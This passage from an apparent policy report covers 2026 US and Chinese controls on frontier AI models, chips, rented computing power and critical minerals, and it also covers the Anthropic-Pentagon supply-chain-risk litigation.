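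In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it promptly about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing.

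These promises resemble what the government had asked for a few days before Fable's release. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on deploying frontier models (Mayer Brown, 2026). The order rejected any requirement for permission before release, according to the Cairo Review. Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could force a model off the market anyway. A developer that knows this is less free to refuse a voluntary request, which gives officials some of the influence they would have under a licensing system.

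The episode also showed that there was no agreed threshold for intervention. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on added capability, whereas a single prompt that unlocked many kinds of attack would score high on most of these measures. The scale would make government action more predictable only if the government also used it.

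### OpenAI and the limits of export law

In late June, while Fable was still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American developer before a release. OpenAI agreed, but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. Its executives could not explain how the White House was approving customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

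The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official then denied that the government had given OpenAI any approval, saying none was necessary. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest product to an order that took effect immediately.

The legal basis of the Fable order is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick extended laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The foreigner receives text but not the model's weights. If the model's answer can count as an export, the same power could reach almost any online AI service.

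The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Kessler said such a letter does not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes the letter quick to issue, but it also raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, like the shortcuts that players considered in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

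Some of the president's allies objected to the restrictions. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warns that limiting access departs from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. The Cairo Review adds that American interventions make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who do not want Washington to be able to cut them off.

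By September, the developers were restricting access themselves, mostly by function. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber functions for a small group of testers. Foreign customers can use the public versions for ordinary work, but a foreign government that wants the strongest defensive tools still needs an American company's approval, and probably the US government's.

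### Manus and the talks in Beijing

China has also tried to keep AI technology from leaving the country, starting before Mythos appeared. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry examined the deal despite the move, and that a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, then resulted in the deal's reversal.

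The method had a precedent too. In 2020, the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. Beijing then added algorithms to its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. This gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that such a step would mirror Washington's recent moves. The report came within four weeks of the Fable order and three months after Mythos Preview had given Beijing a reason to rethink its policy, so the timing does not show which mattered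 more.

### What the October draft would control

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

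According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited group includes systems that can generate malicious code, hide it from security software, and attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes AI agents used in such sensitive systems, and models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services. Technologies that would need a licence include tools for discovering vulnerabilities, designs for certain AI and memory chips, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster. Some of the voice-recognition and minority-language translation technologies on the list have little to do with frontier models.

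For frontier models, the draft would require a licence to export "core technology", which means the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
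- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations. These can measure overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft names no ranking body, so a model could qualify through a high place on a single narrow list.

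The parameter condition matters because the computation condition alone would miss some very large Chinese models. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token (a short piece of text), a design called mixture of experts. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training would need about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit of 10²⁶, and would reach the limit only with about 175 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters at once, it would reach the limit with about 7 trillion tokens.

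Reports differ on how training data affects these conditions. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the 2-trillion-parameter limit as applying to models trained on "important data". China's cyberspace regulator defines this as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe important data as a separate ground for control. On their more detailed reading, a developer cannot avoid the size limit by training without such data.

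A model trained on important data could need a licence even if the data never leaves China. The draft makes an exception if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, does not substantially improve core research in its field, is properly protected and does not reappear in the model's answers. It also excludes important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, neither exception exempts a model from the separate controls on size, computation and ranking.

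### What counts as an export

The consequences for a foreign customer depend mainly on how it gets the model. The table shows how the draft applies to a model that meets one of the three conditions.

| How the foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API (a connection between the customer's software and the developer's) | No export control |
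| From servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Export, but possibly with an automatic licence |
| By running the weights on its own servers under a contract | Export that needs a licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | No export control |
| By downloading weights published after the rules take effect | Less clear; an automatic licence may be available |
| By buying the developer and its technology | Export that needs a licence |

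The commerce ministry says that technology falls outside the controls once it is public through open-source release or academic papers. That protects people who already use Kimi K3, but it does not clearly cover the first publication of a new model's weights. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licensing. Little will change for open models if licences really are automatic, but otherwise Beijing will be able to stop a release.

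The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the model itself but leaves developers free to sell access to foreigners. The American order of June did almost the opposite by stopping foreigners from using a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. Under the Chinese draft's rules, a Singaporean bank could have kept using Fable 5 through its API.

### Registration and the wait for a final list

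The draft has no legal effect on licences until the ministries adopt it, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, allow its use abroad, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of it. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The rule also covers exports already under way on 16 October.

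ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. The form covers the recipient, the end use, the level of secrecy, and any exports made without a contract. The last item may be aimed at open releases and code shared within a corporate group. The rule on foreign control would cover a future deal like Meta's purchase of Manus.

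The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the ministries would settle the scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also treats the list as a proposal.

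Chinese developers changed their releases while an export ban was still only proposed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

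The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but other causes are plausible. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave every Chinese developer a reason for caution. Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft but soon after the reported talks with the government. Before the release, it had carried out security reviews and warned organisations of vulnerabilities. ChinaTalk had pointed out that developers also had an incentive to publish large models before the new controls took effect, because they could avoid the controls by doing so.

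### Why Beijing wrote the draft

Some details of the Chinese draft imitate US policy. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in a 2023 US executive order and later in export rules that the Trump administration withdrew, and the Chinese ministry says it considered international practice. But the two governments restrict different things. Copying the Fable order would have meant closing Chinese APIs to foreigners, and the draft explicitly leaves them open.

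The ministry's main stated reason is to prevent misuse, especially attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. This fits the ban on malicious-code systems and the licences for tools that discover vulnerabilities. Keeping a model behind an API can also help prevent misuse, because the provider can watch for attacks and close accounts. But a model's popularity or training efficiency is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and fear of cyberattacks cannot explain controls on solar-panel production.

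A third possibility is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. ChinaTalk says that in recent years the catalogue has listed technologies whose production China dominates and on which other countries depend. Officials can grant or refuse licences individually, and can soften a draft in return for concessions. On 24 November, after suspending certain mineral controls on the United States for a year, China extended the suspension by only two months, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). A short extension lets China keep threatening to reimpose the controls. The threat is fairly weak for AI models, however, because foreigners would keep API access and every model already published, and would mainly risk losing the weights of future models.

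Protecting Chinese industry explains more of the draft than any of these. The controls cover technical knowledge that a foreign competitor could use, and the takeover of companies that have it, but leave Chinese firms free to sell their services abroad. The draft also covers solar power and biomedicine, which is consistent with protecting industry. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that China holds a growing edge in both of those industries and in AI. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call the revision routine but also say it is meant to prevent an outflow of core technologies.

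The main problem with this explanation is that controls could hurt the companies they are meant to protect. Chinese developers won users and trust abroad by publishing their weights, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the limit. The promised automatic licences suggest that the ministry sees the problem. Beijing also may not treat industrial protection and security as separate. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

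The final list and its timing may clarify the ministries' motives. If they keep the cyber prohibitions but drop the top-ten condition and the rules on chip design, preventing misuse was probably the priority. If they hold back the list while negotiations with Washington go well and adopt it soon after a new American sanction, that will strengthen the case that they wanted bargaining leverage.

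## The record: chips, rented computing power and critical minerals

The United States and China have argued about hardware for longer than about any AI model. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers need for training, and China has restricted metals that go into American chips and weapons. The table lists the main steps, with a dash where the other side made no identifiable reply.

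| Date | Actor | Measure | Domain | Stage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Economic: chips | Withhold | — |
| Aug 2023 | China | Licences for gallium and germanium, later also antimony | Economic: minerals | Withhold | — |
| Oct 2023 | US | Wider rule covering more chips and more countries | Economic: chips | Withhold | Licences for graphite |
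| 2 Dec 2024 | US | Further chip controls and over 140 Entity List designations | Economic: chips | Withhold | Minerals ban the next day |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Economic: minerals | Withhold | — |
| Apr 2025 | US | Tariffs on most trading partners | Economic: tariffs | Impose costs | Licences for seven rare earths |
| Apr 2025 | US | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Economic: chips | Withhold | A bargain over magnets in July |
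| Sept 2025 | US | Extension of Entity List limits to subsidiaries | Economic: technology | Withhold | Wider rare-earth controls |
| 9 Oct 2025 | China | Wider controls on rare earths and battery materials | Economic: minerals | Withhold | Tariff threat, then a truce |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Both | Truce on tariffs and export controls | Economic | None: restraint | Later extended to 10 Jan 2027 |
| Dec 2025 | US | Permission to sell the H200 chip to China | Economic: chips | None: relaxation | — |
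| 16 Nov 2026 | US | Rule on rented computing power and on shipments to five countries | Economic, technical | Withhold; threaten third countries | Threat of countermeasures |
| 23 Nov 2026 | US | Entity List designation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | Economic: chips | Impose costs on a third party | — |
| 24 Nov 2026 | China | Two more months' pause in the minerals ban | Economic: minerals | None: restraint | — |
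| 25 Nov 2026 | US | Plan for a 20 per cent tariff on China | Economic: tariffs | Warn | A vague threat of "necessary measures" |

The Chinese steps in the table were reactions to chip rules, blacklistings and tariffs. None was a direct reply to a model release.

### Metals in reply to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the October 2022 rule with the stated purpose of holding back China's advanced weapons and military decision-making. The rule left older types of chip alone, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). A year later the bureau widened the rule because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the first limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the bureau also extended licence requirements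 to 43 countries to stop shipments through middlemen. In the terms used earlier, the bureau escalated both vertically and horizontally.

The clearest retaliation came in December 2024. The bureau issued a third round of controls on 2 December (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, 2024), and China's minerals ban followed a day later (Caras y Caretas, *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto*, 2026). China could act so quickly because it already required export licences for these metals and only had to refuse them for the United States. It had probably prepared the ban in advance.

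The ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies obtained the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Chips have reached China through third countries too. How much a ban hurts also depends on the metal. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts China's share of 2025 world production at 99 per cent for primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent for mined antimony.

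Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and widened the controls that October. According to Bloomberg, Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October controls and then, on 9 November, the minerals ban. The minerals ban's suspension was originally due to end on 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*. Exporters still needed licences, and the ban on supplying the US military stayed in force.

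### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2023 limits. It relented in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, so the administration had in effect traded access to chips for access to minerals.

In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's.

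Nvidia still has to apply for licences, which the Commerce Department grants case by case. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, a republished news report, cites data from a House committee showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The number of chips that reached China may be lower.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China for three months, then loosened them while Chinese models kept improving. The strength of those models would have been a reason to keep the limits tight, so the needs of trade talks explain the loosening better. So does an argument from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other business figures close to Trump. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure*,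 they contend that China will have less incentive to develop its own chips if it can buy good American ones.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened, because data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers.

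The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. The rule took effect on 19 November. It says "super intelligence" where earlier rules said AI, because an executive order changed the government's term. One of its two main parts covers data centres anywhere abroad that provide substantial computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The other requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil for any purpose, unless the recipient is an American company.

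| Situation | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Chips for a foreign data centre that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence, decided case by case |
| The same, with an American company running the data centre | Licence; no exemption |
| Supply above the threshold that began before the rule | Licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Computing power used only to recommend products or content | No licence, but a report to the bureau |
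| Shipment to a local company in the five countries | Licence, decided case by case |
| Shipment to an American company in the five countries | No licence, but monthly reports |

Before the rule appeared, *The Information* reported that American-run data centres would be exempt if they blocked Chinese users, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The final text exempts American companies only from the five-country licences, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the control on remote access has no such exception. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the five countries, but the rule's summary does not name it. The addition probably reflects older licence requirements that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final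 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored for several groups of countries.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many H100s would take nearly two and a half years to complete a training run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the earlier example of a model above the size limit in China's draft export list. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to run small experiments, but not to train a flagship model.

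The H200 approvals seem inconsistent with this limit, because the approved chips would amount to about 1,200 times the threshold if all of them were as powerful as an H200. The two policies are easier to reconcile if the US government is mainly concerned with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, which Chinese companies could rent in Southeast Asia but not buy.

A data centre can also fall under the rule long after it bought its chips. The bureau treats a change from permitted to prohibited use as a "transfer", which needs a licence even if the chips stay where they are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve its doubts before shipping.

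The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance from the bureau that providing computing power was a service outside export law, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it more authority, but Congress has not passed it. The Fable order raised a similar question about a model's answers.

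The bureau now also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It reads the existing ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China as covering a data centre abroad whose main remote user is Chinese, and it advises companies that broke the ban to report themselves. Many companies had understood the 2023 wording differently. Even if a court rejects the new reading, the risk of prosecution gives operators a reason to drop Chinese customers before the 90 days end.

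### Why the rule came in November

China's progress on AI models explains the rule's purpose fairly well. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, and it lists cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the dangers. The July allegations about Kimi K3 and servers in Thailand gave officials a concrete case.

But parts of the policy are older than K3. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* describes a Commerce Department draft, reported in July 2025, that would have restricted chip shipments to those two countries and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The rule of November 2026 does both. The draft left open what conditions should apply to American chips in overseas data centres. K3 could therefore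 have influenced the remote-access part of the policy more than the rest, but Congress was already considering remote access in 2025.

A scandal at Nvidia better explains the timing. From late October 2026, news reports linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, which runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. US authorities had been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and US officials reportedly suspected Alice Huang of spying for Beijing. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and China denies the espionage allegations. Jensen Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, under pressure from Trump.

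The rule came out during Huang's 11-day absence, four days after he resigned. At 132 pages, it must have been in progress before then, and Reuters reported on the day he resigned that Chinese AI companies were already trying to book overseas computing power before a rule arrived. The scandal probably determined when the existing draft was released and may have made the final version stricter. But it can't fully explain the rule, because the rule stayed in force after Huang returned and the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List the day he was reinstated.

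Pressure also came from Congress, where three Republican committee chairmen called on 12 November for four chip bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, to be added to the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. The midterm elections earlier that month had shown that many voters were unhappy with the AI industry.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, shows the dispute between departments by describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely announces that somebody else wrote its rule, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of a split over whether to issue it. Commerce officials had also faced criticism for failing to act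 against Megaspeed. But the Commerce Department had drafted the Southeast Asian curbs in 2025, so the dispute better explains who pushed the rule through than what it contains. The dispute could matter more from now on, because Commerce, which did not write the rule, processes the licences and can make it strict or lenient.

Chinese progress seems to have motivated the rule, and the scandal seems to have triggered it. A version of the rule might well have appeared without K3. If the scandal hadn't happened, the rule would probably have come later, with Nvidia's chief executive lobbying against it.

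### Beijing's threat and the Shenzhen summit

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, quotes the ministry as threatening "countermeasures" if the United States persisted and asking for talks. The ministry argued that the rule contradicted understandings between the two leaders and endangered chip supply chains. It did not name a measure or set a deadline, so its reply belongs to the stage of assessing and warning, even though the American rule had gone well beyond that stage.

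Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting was conspicuously warm, with Xi greeting Trump at the airport, but it did not settle the chip dispute. China said there would be an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV. The first accounts gave no starting date for the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's imports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a new bilateral Board of Trade had met for the first time on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow. Farm trade was an easier subject than chips, and a deal could help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in the midterms.

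On 24 November, the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* reports that the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, together with stricter checks on graphite, stays suspended from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The trade truce and the pause in the October 2025 rare-earth controls end on 10 January, which is why press reports give both dates as the end of China's concessions. If the truce lapsed, Beijing could bring back the rare-earth controls and still have 17 days to decide about the other metals.

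The next day, Washington announced plans for tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent on China. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". The tariff was unlikely to be a response to China's actions on AI, given the stated reason for it and the number of countries involved. Beijing does not appear to have carried out its threat over the chip rule by 4 December, and the rule remained in force.

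### Why neither government went further

China could have brought back the rare-earth controls or let the minerals ban resume, but it had good reasons to wait. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, argues that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further export controls, because other people in his administration were behind the latest ones. Retaliation would have hurt Trump, the American most inclined to make a deal, just before another meeting expected in Miami in December. It would also have strengthened the case for tougher chip laws in Congress. And when licences are decided case by case, China can negotiate over them before any harm is certain.

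The United States also stopped short of its strongest options. It did not withdraw permission for H200 sales or put DeepSeek on the Entity List. Chinese mineral controls had caused shortages in 2025, and fear of a repeat weighed against tougher chip restrictions. Washington is looking for other suppliers. Trump promoted minerals deals with India, Australia and Japan on 17 November, but such deals are unlikely to replace Chinese supply by January.

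Financial markets gave Washington another reason for restraint. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent on the day Huang returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Trump and Vice-President JD Vance also reportedly regarded Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. Critics suspect Trump had a private motive. His disclosures show he owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage the stock without his involvement.

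Both governments are behaving much as players do in RAND's repeated race game, and because suspensions last only two months, either side can soon punish a breach. But their restraint may weaken if they expect a last round. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. A new Congress arrives in January, and Democrats are promising stricter chip controls.

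### Costs for third countries

Much of the immediate burden fell on countries that had taken no part in the dispute. A local cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same country can import them without one if it files a monthly report. Whatever its purpose, this exemption gives an advantage over local firms to Oracle and other American companies, which were already investing heavily in Malaysian data centres.

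Data centres also have to identify their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information, and that operators could lose revenue if Chinese tenants leave. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

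The rule threatens governments as well as companies. The bureau said it would look for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. If it did, the United States would move from withholding its own chips to penalizing countries outside the dispute, which is the third of the four stages.

Some of the harm falls on countries that host few of the data centres in question. Holland & Knight notes that the rule's provisions on chip manufacturing will disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips unless the bureau has already approved them, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify for the simpler "authorized" status. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, a considerable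 side effect if confirmed. It also says it was unclear whether Japan, which also faces Chinese rare-earth restrictions, would get the relief that Beijing had just extended to the United States.

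## The record: investigations, lawsuits and orders against AI developers

Investigations and lawsuits mostly reach domestic companies, unlike chip and mineral controls, which mainly restrict foreigners. The best-documented legal conflict of 2026 was between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The litigation put the two sides' private emails in the court record, so outsiders can compare the official reasons with what officials wrote at the time.

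### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms of use for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

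In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

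On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

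Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The table covers the dispute from Hegseth's ultimatum onward. All dates except the last come from the California court's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The last comes from *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

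| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth sets a deadline | 0 |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses | 2 |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | 3 |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation | 7 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts | 13 |
| 26 March | California court suspends the bans and one designation | 30 |
| 8 April | Washington appeals court leaves the other designation in force | 43 |
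| 27 August | California court rules mostly for Anthropic | 184 |
| 25 September | Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon | 213 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | 231 |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing | 267 |

In three days, the Pentagon went from a warning to the third of the four stages, imposing burdens on third parties. It could have just switched to another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easier. The dispute was over the terms for deploying an existing model. Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Beijing, until 7 April, so fear of its capabilities cannot explain the designation.

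### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws at once. Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of the title on public contracts, which Congress passed in 2018, gives a similar power. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore needed a separate case in California against the section 3252 designation and the wider bans.

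Section 3252 defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The record did not describe any less intrusive measure that officials considered.

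Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Some of the strongest evidence came from Michael, whose memo of 2 March called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, but who emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a new contract. The government had also retreated in court from its claim that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

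The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), but her two colleagues outvoted her in September.

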